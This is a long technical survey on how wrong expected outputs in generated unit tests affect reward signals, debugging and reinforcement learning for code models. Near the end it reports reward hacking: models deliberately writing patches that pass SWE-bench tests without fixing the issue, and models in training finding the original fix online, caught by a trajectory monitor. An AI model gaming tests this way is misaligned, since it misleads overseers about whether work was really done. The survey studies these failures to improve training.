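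An audit that finds no errors also needs an interval. Its upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent cases, so if none of 30 correct programs fails its suite, the true rate could still be about 10%.

Wrong tests can lower the false-pass rate. A suite in which every expected output is wrong will fail every faulty program, along with every correct one. The audit should therefore also count the faulty programs that fail at least one fault-revealing test. If there are 40 of these in the example, the other 25 of the 65 faulty programs that failed did so only because of wrong tests.

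Precision also has to be adjusted for how common bugs are, because every program in the audit has one. Of the 135 tests that fail on these programs, 60 are fault-revealing, a precision of 44%. If only 5% of the functions in the real project had bugs, 500 of every 10,000 tests would be for faulty functions, and 135 of those would fail (60 fault-revealing and 75 invalid). The other 9,500 would be for correct functions. If the generator made mistakes equally often on correct code, 20% of these tests, or 1,900, would fail. Precision would then be 60/2,035, or about 3%.

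The assumption that the generator makes mistakes equally often for correct and incorrect programs is reasonable if it doesn't see the code. If it sees the code, its expected outputs will probably be more accurate when the code is correct, so the audit should also include tests written from correct programs.

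## How wrong tests change a reward

In reinforcement learning, each program's score is computed directly from its test results, and training makes the model more likely to write programs with higher scores. The damage from a wrong expected output depends on the scoring rule and on whether incorrect programs pass the wrong test.

### Two ways to score a program

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two common rewards. For a problem with K tests, sₖ is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails.

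- The pass-rate reward is r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.
- The all-tests reward is 1 if r = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a problem has ten tests and one of them expects a wrong output. Every correct program fails that test, so it scores 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the all-tests reward. An incorrect program can still earn the all-tests reward if its bug happens to produce the wrong expected output and it passes the other nine tests.

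The all-tests reward therefore depends on suite accuracy, which was only 59% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

Some rewards also depend on the order of the tests. *RefineRL* (2026) describes one that equals the fraction of all the tests that a program passes before its first failure, and another that squares this fraction. If the third of ten tests is wrong, a correct program scores 0.2 under the first rule and 0.04 under the second. If only the last test is wrong, the program scores 0.9 and 0.81. With rewards like these, it makes sense to run the most trustworthy tests first.

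The pass-rate reward tolerates wrong tests better, but it has little advantage when the tests are right. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in four combinations of model and training algorithm, using the tests that came with the problems. The all-tests reward gave slightly better final accuracy in three of the four, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. Partial credit can give a brute-force program that passes most tests a higher reward than a nearly correct program that fails many because of a small mistake. The experiment did not include wrong tests, so it doesn't show which reward works better with generated tests.

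### The expected gap in score

A useful reward gives correct programs higher scores than incorrect ones. To see when generated tests do this, take one correct program, one incorrect program and one randomly chosen test, and define three probabilities:

- a is the probability that the test's expected output is right (its output accuracy).
- q is the probability that the incorrect program passes a test whose expected output is right.
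- w is the probability that the incorrect program passes a test whose expected output is wrong.

The correct program passes exactly the tests with right outputs, so its expected score is a. The incorrect program can pass either kind of test, so its expected score is aq + (1 − a)w. Subtracting gives the expected gap per test:

gap = a(1 − q) − (1 − a)w

The first term is the share of fault-revealing tests and the second is the share of fault-enforcing tests. Weak tests add a point to both programs and invalid tests add nothing to either, so neither kind of test affects the gap. In the invented audit in the previous section, 60 of 500 tests were fault-revealing and 25 were fault-enforcing, so the gap is (60 − 25)/500, or 0.07.

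The formula assumes that each input has exactly one right output, so that every correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Ambiguous specifications, invalid inputs and flaky tests break this assumption. The three probabilities apply to one problem and one incorrect program, since a different bug would have a different q and w. Predicting the effect of adding tests requires the tests to be independent, but the formula itself doesn't.

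For example, let a = 0.58, about what the larger models achieved when Prasad and colleagues asked them for tests that expose subtle bugs. Let q also be 0.58, so the incorrect program passes 58% of the right tests.

If the wrong outputs have little to do with the incorrect program's bug, that program will rarely match them. With w = 0.1, the correct program passes 58% of the tests on average and the incorrect one 38%, a gap of 0.58 × 0.42 − 0.42 × 0.1, or about +0.20.

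If the tests share the incorrect program's bug, w is much higher. With w = 0.6, the gap is 0.58 × 0.42 − 0.42 × 0.6, or about −0.01. The correct program still passes 58% of the tests, but the incorrect one now passes 59%. Output accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

The next table shows how often the correct program would pass strictly more tests than the incorrect one, assuming independent tests.

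| Number of tests | Unrelated errors (w = 0.1) | Shared errors (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 84% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

When errors are unrelated, a hundred tests rank the two programs correctly almost every time, even though 42 of them are wrong on average. If the tests share errors, the chance of a correct ranking rises at first, but only because ties become rarer. It then falls, and would approach zero with enough tests.

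Rearranging the formula shows how accurate the tests must be. The gap is positive when a is greater than w/(1 − q + w). With q = 0.58, this threshold is 19% for w = 0.1 and 59% for w = 0.6.

Functions that return only true or false are harder to score reliably, because an incorrect program passes a wrong test whenever it also gets that input wrong. Even if the test's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, w is 1 − q, or 0.42 in this example. The gap shrinks to about 0.07, and ranking the programs as reliably as with w = 0.1 takes roughly 15 times as many tests.

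The all-tests reward behaves differently because each additional test is another chance to fail. With five independent tests, the correct program in the example would score a point 6.6% of the time. The incorrect program would score 0.8% of the time with w = 0.1 and 7.1% with w = 0.6. Because wrong outputs tend to cluster, the real figure for correct programs would probably be higher.

### Reward precision in CURE

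Wang and colleagues reach the same formula in their work on CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. They score a program by the number of generated tests it passes, and define reward precision as the probability that a correct program scores strictly higher than an incorrect one. The table above shows this probability.

In their notation, p_u is the probability that a test is right. The probability that an incorrect program passes is p₀₁ for a right test and p₀₀ for a wrong one. These correspond to a, q and w. They prove that reward precision approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows if and only if μ > 0, where

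μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

In the proof, the two programs are fixed and the tests are independent draws. The score difference after m tests is a sum of m terms, each equal to 1, 0 or −1, with mean μ, so the average difference per test approaches μ as m grows. When μ > 0, reward precision is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). As m grows, reward precision approaches one half if μ is 0, and 0 if μ is negative.

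The bound is very loose. For μ = 0.20 and 100 tests, it guarantees a reward precision of only 40%, while the direct calculation gives over 99.9%. The bound guarantees 95% only with about 590 tests. In practice, the sign of μ is more useful than the bound.

This condition is less strict than the one by Xu and colleagues, which GPT-4o's tests for subtle bugs did not meet. An incorrect program can pass a wrong test only if the input exposes its bug, because its output is right on all other inputs. At most 21% of GPT-4o's tests could therefore be fault-enforcing, while 33% were fault-revealing, so μ was at least 0.12 on average. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation gives a μ between −0.10 and 0.15, so its tests may have favoured the incorrect programs.

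Wang and colleagues use μ to train the test writer. For each problem, they use trusted tests to decide which of the sampled programs are correct. A generated test that every correct program passes earns a point for each incorrect program it rejects. A test that fails any correct program loses a point for each incorrect program it accepts. (The printed formula multiplies over all the sampled programs instead of only the correct ones. Taken literally, it could never give a positive reward, so anyone implementing the method should follow the verbal description.)

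A simpler reward, which gives a test 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise, encourages trivial tests. With this reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of the right tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With the reward based on μ, these rates fell to 36.5% and 9.1%. At these lower rates, μ would be positive even if only 13% of the tests were right.

That threshold offers limited reassurance because it uses averages over many problems. An average w of 9% could mean that w is 9% on every problem, or that it is 60% on 15% of the problems and zero on the rest. In the second case, more tests would help on most problems but could hurt on the other 15%.

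### One group of eight programs

Reward precision compares two programs, but training usually compares a whole group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the model writes several programs for the same problem. The algorithm then converts each program's reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with positive advantages more likely and programs with negative advantages less likely.

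Suppose a model writes eight versions of the leap-year function. Three are correct. Three check only divisibility by 4, so they wrongly return true for 1900. The other two reject every year divisible by 100, so they wrongly return false for 2000.

A second model writes five tests, for 2024, 2023, 2000, 1900 and 2026, and gets one expected output wrong. In the first case, it makes an unrelated mistake and expects true for 2026, which none of the eight programs returns. In the second case, it has seen one of the programs that check only divisibility by 4, and it copies that program's output of true for 1900. Output accuracy is 80% in both cases. The table uses the pass-rate reward.

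| Programs | Score with 2026 wrong | Advantage | Score with 1900 wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 0.8 | +1.29 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| Three that check only divisibility by 4 | 0.6 | −0.77 | 1.0 | +1.12 |
| Two that reject every century | 0.6 | −0.77 | 0.6 | −1.44 |

In the first case, training reinforces the three correct programs. The wrong test does no harm because all eight programs fail it. This lowers every score by 0.2, and subtracting the mean cancels that out, so the advantages are the same as if all five tests were right.

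In the second case, training reinforces the programs that check only divisibility by 4 and makes the correct programs slightly less likely. The correct programs still score 0.8, but the group mean has risen from 0.675 to 0.825.

Under the all-tests reward, every program fails the wrong test for 2026 and scores 0, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With the copied test for 1900, the three programs with the matching bug score 1 and get an advantage of +1.29, while the other five score 0 and get −0.77. Training therefore discourages the correct programs as strongly as the ones that reject every century.

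Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify the advantage given to a program with a rare bug. If seven of the eight programs were correct and one checked only divisibility by 4, the all-tests reward would give the buggy program an advantage of +2.65 and each correct program −0.38. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, which makes these numbers smaller in magnitude but doesn't change their signs.

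In the second case of the table, the correct programs still outscore the two that reject every century, but a program has a positive advantage only if it scores above the group mean. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives an example with two partly correct programs, one of which passes an additional hard test. Under a reward that gives harder tests more weight, that program scores higher than the other but still has an advantage of −0.21, because both are below the group mean.

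### Independent and shared errors

Training can also lead code and tests to share the same errors if one model writes both and earns a reward when they agree. *Code-A1* (2026) calls this "self-collusion" and tries to prevent it by training separate models for code and tests, with opposing goals.

Much of the theory about wrong rewards assumes independent errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use Youden's J, the share of correct programs that a checker accepts minus the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. For a single random test, J equals the score gap above. They show that in GRPO the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of incorrect ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the model learns, and errors only slow it down. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, incorrect programs come to dominate.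 In their experiments on Python tasks with artificially flipped rewards, the direction of learning also changed at J = 0.

Even in experiments of this kind, tests with the same J can produce models with different scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that when J was 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 if most errors were false failures and 14.6 if most were false passes, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

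Errors from real tests also don't average out the way random flips do, because a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program once will accept it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred additional tests per problem. The original tests made the training reward look 8.4 points higher, but after 400 steps the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. Longer training or larger models could give a different result. The false passes in this experiment came mostly from missing tests. A test with a wrong expected output could do more damage, because it also penalises correct programs.

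In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) inserted different kinds of errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. False failures that depended on the answer's format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. False passes that depended on a property of the answer were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

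In these experiments, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted answers slightly above or slightly below it, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. A one-sided error pushes the model consistently in one direction. A wrong expected output that matches a common bug probably acts in a similar way, although the experiments did not use unit tests.

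The closest evidence from code comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. They had a model write test inputs without expected outputs, ran 16 of the model's programs on each input, and treated the most common output as correct. If most of the programs share a bug, this method treats the buggy output as correct.

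Of the programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44% were still wrong for Qwen3-4B and 52% for Qwen3-8B. Some had a shared bug, and others were wrong only on cases that the inputs missed. Low agreement was more informative, since over 91% of the programs that agreed with the majority on at most half of the inputs were wrong.

Using this score directly as the reward for Qwen3-4B raised the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt from 26.0% to 27.8%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 34.4% to 30.9%. The model had become more consistent, including in its mistakes. When training no longer reinforced the higher-scoring half of each group and only discouraged the lower-scoring half, with a limit on how random the model's choices could become, the two shares rose to 36.7% and 46.3%. It therefore seems safer to use tests to reject programs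 than to certify them when the tests may share the programs' bugs.

### More tests and repaired tests in CodeRM

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, tried adding more generated tests. For each problem, one model wrote 100 candidate programs and another wrote 100 tests, and they chose the program that passed the most tests. Each test was a small suite of several cases, and a program had to pass every case to earn a point.

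CodeRM-8B is a test generator based on Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing programs with its tests instead of at random raised accuracy on HumanEval Plus from 53.6% to 72.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 83.0% to 86.4% for GPT-4o-mini. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, Llama 3 8B improved only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

Adding tests helped with every test writer tried, especially on hard problems. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, going from one test to 100 gave gains of 11% for Llama 3 8B's programs and 5% for Llama 3 70B's. This suggests that the score gap was positive on most problems.

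Ma and colleagues also report the share of passing programs that are incorrect and the share of failing programs that are correct. The next table converts these figures into the share of incorrect programs that pass and the share of correct programs that fail. With 100 tests, a program passes if no other candidate scores higher.

| Test writer | False failures, one test | False failures, 100 tests | False passes, one test | False passes, 100 tests |
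|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 30% | 6% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| CodeRM-8B | 50% | 21% | 7% | 18% |

A single CodeRM-8B test failed half of the correct programs, probably because one wrong case was enough to fail a program. Voting over 100 tests reduced this to about a fifth, but false passes more than doubled, partly because the voting rule always accepts the highest-scoring candidates, even when every candidate is wrong. That is reasonable for choosing one program to submit, but as a training reward it would reinforce incorrect programs on the problems that the model can't yet solve.

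To train CodeRM-8B, Ma and colleagues needed many tests with correct expected outputs. They had Llama 3.1 70B write tests for problems with known solutions and ran each test on the solution. If a test failed, they showed the model the result and asked it to correct the expected output. This is the usual repair loop, except that the code is a trusted solution from the dataset.

Repair removes wrong outputs but not weak tests. Ma and colleagues therefore had a weaker model write incorrect solutions, and removed tests that failed to reject them. On MBPP Plus, the untrained generator's tests gave an accuracy of 63.3%. Training the generator on repaired tests without this filter raised accuracy to 65.0%, and adding the filter raised it to 66.3%. They did not report results without the repair, so the separate benefit of correcting the outputs is unknown.

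The training method may also encourage shared errors. The prompt gives the test writer both the problem and a solution, and in training the solution is always a trusted one. In the printed example, the test calculates its expected value with the same formula as the solution. Training on such examples can teach a generator to treat the code in its prompt as correct. When it later writes tests for candidate programs, that code may be wrong, and if the generator copies a wrong formula into the test, the candidate earns a point for its incorrect output.

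## What happened when such tests guided debugging and training

The damage from wrong expected outputs is clearest in debugging, because a single false failure can lead a model to rewrite a correct program. The damage is harder to see in training, where a test suite with wrong expected outputs can even make the results look better.

### Debugging with the model's own tests

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback for self-debugging, in which a model revises its program when one of its own tests fails. The model received either only a verdict that its program was wrong, or the verdict plus details of the test input, the expected output and what the program returned. The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval+ before debugging and after two rounds, for four models from 2024.

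| Model | Before debugging | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Trusted tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models got worse with their own tests and better with trusted ones. For every model, both effects were stronger when it saw details of the test results than when it saw only a pass-or-fail verdict.

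The models had written few wrong programs for correct tests to catch. Claude's first programs were correct for 146 of the 164 problems, but 71 of its test suites contained a wrong expected output. Even if all 18 wrong programs had wrong suites, the other 53 wrong suites would have failed correct programs, about three for every wrong program. After two rounds, 130 programs were correct, a net loss of 16, so Claude must have ignored or recovered from much of the false feedback. GPT-4o did neither in one case, when it changed a correct program to satisfy the wrong `can_arrange` test described earlier.

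Writing more tests didn't help. After one round with details, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.1% with ten or fifteen tests and 83.5% with twenty.

On 450 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved. Its first programs solved only 46.0% of them, so a failed test was much more likely to have met a wrong program. After two rounds, it solved 49.1% with verdicts and 48.0% with details. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast in the same way: on the easier problems, most failures fell on correct programs, and on LiveCodeBench most fell on wrong ones. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite for LiveCodeBench, but the explanation after it shows that this is a slip.)

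The number of wrong programs can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved even fewer LiveCodeBench problems at first, 30.2% and 35.8%, and both got worse when they debugged with their own tests. They lost mostly on easy problems, where their first programs were usually right, and gained little on harder ones. When a test correctly rejects a wrong program, it helps only if the model can then fix the program. Claude fell from 55.8% to 49.3% with detailed feedback and lost ground at every level of difficulty.

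Chen and colleagues also tried hiding the expected output. The model saw only the test input and the values of the program's variables during the run, and had to decide whether anything was wrong. All four models improved on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HumanEval+, three models solved one more problem each and Claude solved three fewer. Hiding the expected outputs avoided most of the damage, but it didn't make debugging very useful.

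### Accepting an edit only if more tests pass

Prasad and colleagues kept the expected outputs but made a wrong one less likely to make a program worse. In their procedure, UTDebug, the model writes three tests per round and sees the details of one that its program fails. The system then goes back to the old program unless the revised one passes more of the three tests.

Suppose a correct leap-year function is run against three tests, which expect true for 2024, false for 2023 and, wrongly, true for 2025. An edit that makes the function return true for every year passes the third test but breaks the second, so the system rejects it. If the wrong test instead expects true for 1900, an edit that drops the century rule passes all three tests, and the system accepts a wrong program. The system's acceptance rule works when the wrong output conflicts with the other tests, but fails when that output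 fits a simpler version of the specification.

Using the trained generator's tests, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% of the 325 less selected MBPP+ programs with the acceptance rule and 34.4% without it. The majority vote on expected outputs added 11 points, compared with 3 for the rule, so getting the outputs right mattered more than checking the edits.

The next table shows the percentage of the 170 subtle bugs that each model repaired in three rounds. In the first column, the model had no tests and wrote its own explanation of what was wrong.

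| Model | No tests | Random tests | Prompted tests | Tests from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5 | 17.1 | 24.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.9 | 22.9 | 40.6 | 45.3 |

Qwen2.5 32B repaired fewer bugs with random tests than with no tests. Debugging stops once a program passes all its tests, and only about a quarter of this model's random inputs exposed the bug, so it probably stopped too early for many faulty programs. False passes, like false failures, can hurt debugging.

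These results look much better than those of Chen and colleagues, but every program in this experiment was wrong at the start, so no rewrite could break a correct program. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the acceptance rule would have protected Claude's 146 correct programs.

Generated tests are safer for choosing among programs than for changing them. Prasad and colleagues had a model write ten programs per problem and three tests for each program, pooled them, and kept the program that passed the most tests. The table compares this method with taking a single program and with choosing the program that a reward model scored highest. The reward model was a separate 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to rate answers.

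| Programs and problems | One program | Reward model | Random tests | Prompted tests | Tests from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval+ | 54.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP+ | 56.0 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval+ | 81.6 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MBPP+ | 65.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 70.1 |

With every kind of test, choosing among ten programs worked better than taking a single program. This fits the score-gap formula, since a wrong test that all ten programs fail doesn't change their ranking. In debugging, the same test would have started an unnecessary repair.

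### Training on tests that pass wrong programs

Training provides less direct evidence, because few experiments reward a model for passing tests whose expected outputs a model predicted. Most use tests written by people or outputs obtained by running correct solutions, so their results are more informative about missing tests than about wrong ones.

The most carefully controlled of these experiments is Zhang's comparison of two reward suites for MBPP, discussed in the previous section. Zhang preregistered the design and main analysis before collecting the data. People wrote the original tests. The extra tests have automatically generated inputs, with expected outputs from a correct solution. Zhang trained the model five times with each suite, using the same 250 problems, random seeds and amount of computation for both.

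Zhang then scored all the trained models on 292 new problems, using the extra tests. Models trained with the extra tests scored 0.2 points higher than those trained without them. The upper limit of the 95% bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the loss that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as small. Five other ways of calculating the limit gave at most 1.07 points. But training as a whole had raised scores by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

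The training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought those tests were producing the better model.

The wrong programs did little harm, probably because correct programs usually passed too and earned the same reward. Every passing program was wrong in only about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program. The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about 15% both early and late in training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes.

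Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed an extra test and confirmed that 48% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input, a different output convention or a time limit. The stricter suite therefore also produced false failures, so the experiment compares two imperfect rewards.

The main result held for two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Training them for 800 steps instead of 400 didn't increase the share of false passes, although a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected in the three Llama runs. On new problems with weak original tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse when trained with the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, so training with the original tests did no consistent harm there either.

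Zhang could also predict which problems would have many false passes. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count flagged 77 of the 250 problems. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs for those problems were false passes, compared with 2% for the rest. Someone with a stricter test suite for the same problems can run this check with little compute and repair or drop the worst problems.

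### Better suites for contest problems

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on harder problems. The researchers had GPT-4o write test inputs and programs that generate more of them, including inputs designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. They took the expected outputs from solutions by human programmers and required two solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

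They compared the resulting collection, HardTests, with TACO, an older collection that also has model-written inputs and outputs from reference solutions. They ran both on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Averaged over difficulty levels, 39% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, compared with 21% for HardTests. TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs, and HardTests rejected 8%.

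TACO's expected outputs come from reference solutions, so its false failures are surprising. One possible cause is that some problems have several right answers. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of their problems needed a special checking function for this reason, such as one that ignores the order of a list. An exact comparison would fail a correct program that gives a different valid answer, even though the expected output is also right.

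To measure how much this affects training, they trained Qwen3-4B once with each test suite, using the all-tests reward on about 5,000 problems, and evaluated each trained model on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

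With 105 problems, the changes in the first column amount to one or two problems, too few to show that TACO's tests made the model worse. The suites differ by eight problems in the second column, which is stronger evidence but still inconclusive.

Two differences could explain why suite quality seems to matter more here than in Zhang's experiment. TACO's tests fail many correct programs as well as passing wrong ones. Its problems are also harder, so a group of sampled programs is less likely to include a correct one. When none is correct, training may reinforce only a wrong program that passed the tests.

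He and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on programs it had written itself, one for each of about 5,000 problems. The model trained on programs that passed HardTests solved 60.0% of problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 54.9% for the model trained on programs that failed. But even training on the passing programs lowered the share of problems solved in a single attempt, from 38.5% to 36.0%.

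### False passes and false failures in real software

Tasks for training coding agents often come from real projects and require the agent to fix a reported issue and pass the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model try to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix to check that the two behaved differently.

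With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted such a patch in 22% of tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 58%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both models saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32%. A patch that behaves differently from the correct fix may also be valid. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates with those lines visible fall to 8% for Sonnet 4 and 22% for Sonnet 5.5.

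Patches that tests had accepted as training data give a better idea of ordinary false passes. Rajan examined 873 such patches from the training data for the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the correct fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym. One of the wrong patches skipped the path that the test checks. No person confirmed these verdicts, and Rajan did not measure how the wrong patches affected the trained models.

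When Rajan had a model write new tests to close the gaps, false failures became the main problem. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the correct fix. Rajan's examples include a wrong import path and a test that asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour, so only some of the failures came from wrong expected outputs. Any of the 65 tests would penalise correct programs if used as a reward. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a benchmark on which only 9% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

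Discarding new tests that fail on the correct fix still leaves some that are too weak to catch the wrong patch they were written for. Rajan asked a model to judge whether each remaining test would catch its wrong patch. The model said yes in 42 cases that could be settled by running the test, and it was right in only 26 of them. Running each test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch is safer.

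Tests written by developers also fail correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions, though the rate for ordinary tasks is probably lower. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training tasks built from GitHub pull requests and the tests that came with them. Some of those tests expect a spelling mistake in the output, and others check behaviour that the task description never mentions, so a program written from the description would fail them.

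The Qwen Team had a model judge whether each task's tests matched its description. Measured against human labels, the best version reached a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% when it could also see the correct fix. Bad tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, so these tasks may have faulty tests instead of being difficult. Removing the flagged tasks before training improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

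### Higher scores without better programs

The Qwen Team also measured how far the score can differ from what it is meant to represent. During training, some models learned to pass tests by taking shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. The team built a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions, and trained one version of the model with a penalty for the shortcuts the monitor detected. The table gives averages over three SWE-bench benchmarks, and the first column is the sum of the other two.

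| Training | All passes | Passes with a detected shortcut | Passes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

The model with the higher pass rate solved far fewer tasks without taking a shortcut. Late in the training run that had no monitor, passes without a shortcut fell sharply, while the overall pass rate could still rise.

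A pass without a detected shortcut isn't quite the same as a correct program. A patch copied from the original fix may work perfectly, but the model has then found the answer without learning to produce it. The same monitor was used to set both the penalty and the score, so any shortcut it missed counts as a success. Developers wrote the tests, and these problems could occur even if every expected output was correct.

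Test-time reinforcement learning relies least on trusted tests. It trains a model on the same problems the model has to solve, without their answers. The version by Xu and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses the most common output of the model's own programs in place of a trusted expected output.

Rewarding agreement directly made Qwen3-4B slightly more successful in single attempts on LiveCodeBench but less successful over 16 attempts, and the loss was larger over 256. Before this training, the model solved 40.1% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and afterwards it solved 31.9%. On three other benchmarks, average success in a single attempt fell slightly, from 13.8% to 13.3%. Agreement had risen partly because the model lost correct programs that were in the minority. A team that measured only agreement, or only single attempts on LiveCodeBench, would have missed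 this.

The method that only discouraged programs with low agreement did much better on the three other benchmarks. It raised the average success rate there to 25.4% with one attempt, and from 25.7% to 39.3% with 16 attempts. Its limit on randomness probably mattered. A similar method without the limit barely changed the one-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench, and the model became so random during training that it eventually collapsed.

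Xu and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, using generated tests to choose among sampled programs. The untrained Qwen3-4B wrote 32 tests per problem, each with a predicted output, to help pick one of up to 32 programs. This raised its accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 26.0% to at most 29.1%, compared with about 36% for a single program from the model trained to avoid low agreement.

Correct expected outputs didn't guarantee general improvement either. When Xu and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the few public tests that come with each problem, the single-attempt success rate on those problems rose from 26.0% to 33.8%. On the three other benchmarks, the average rose only from 13.8% to 14.3%.
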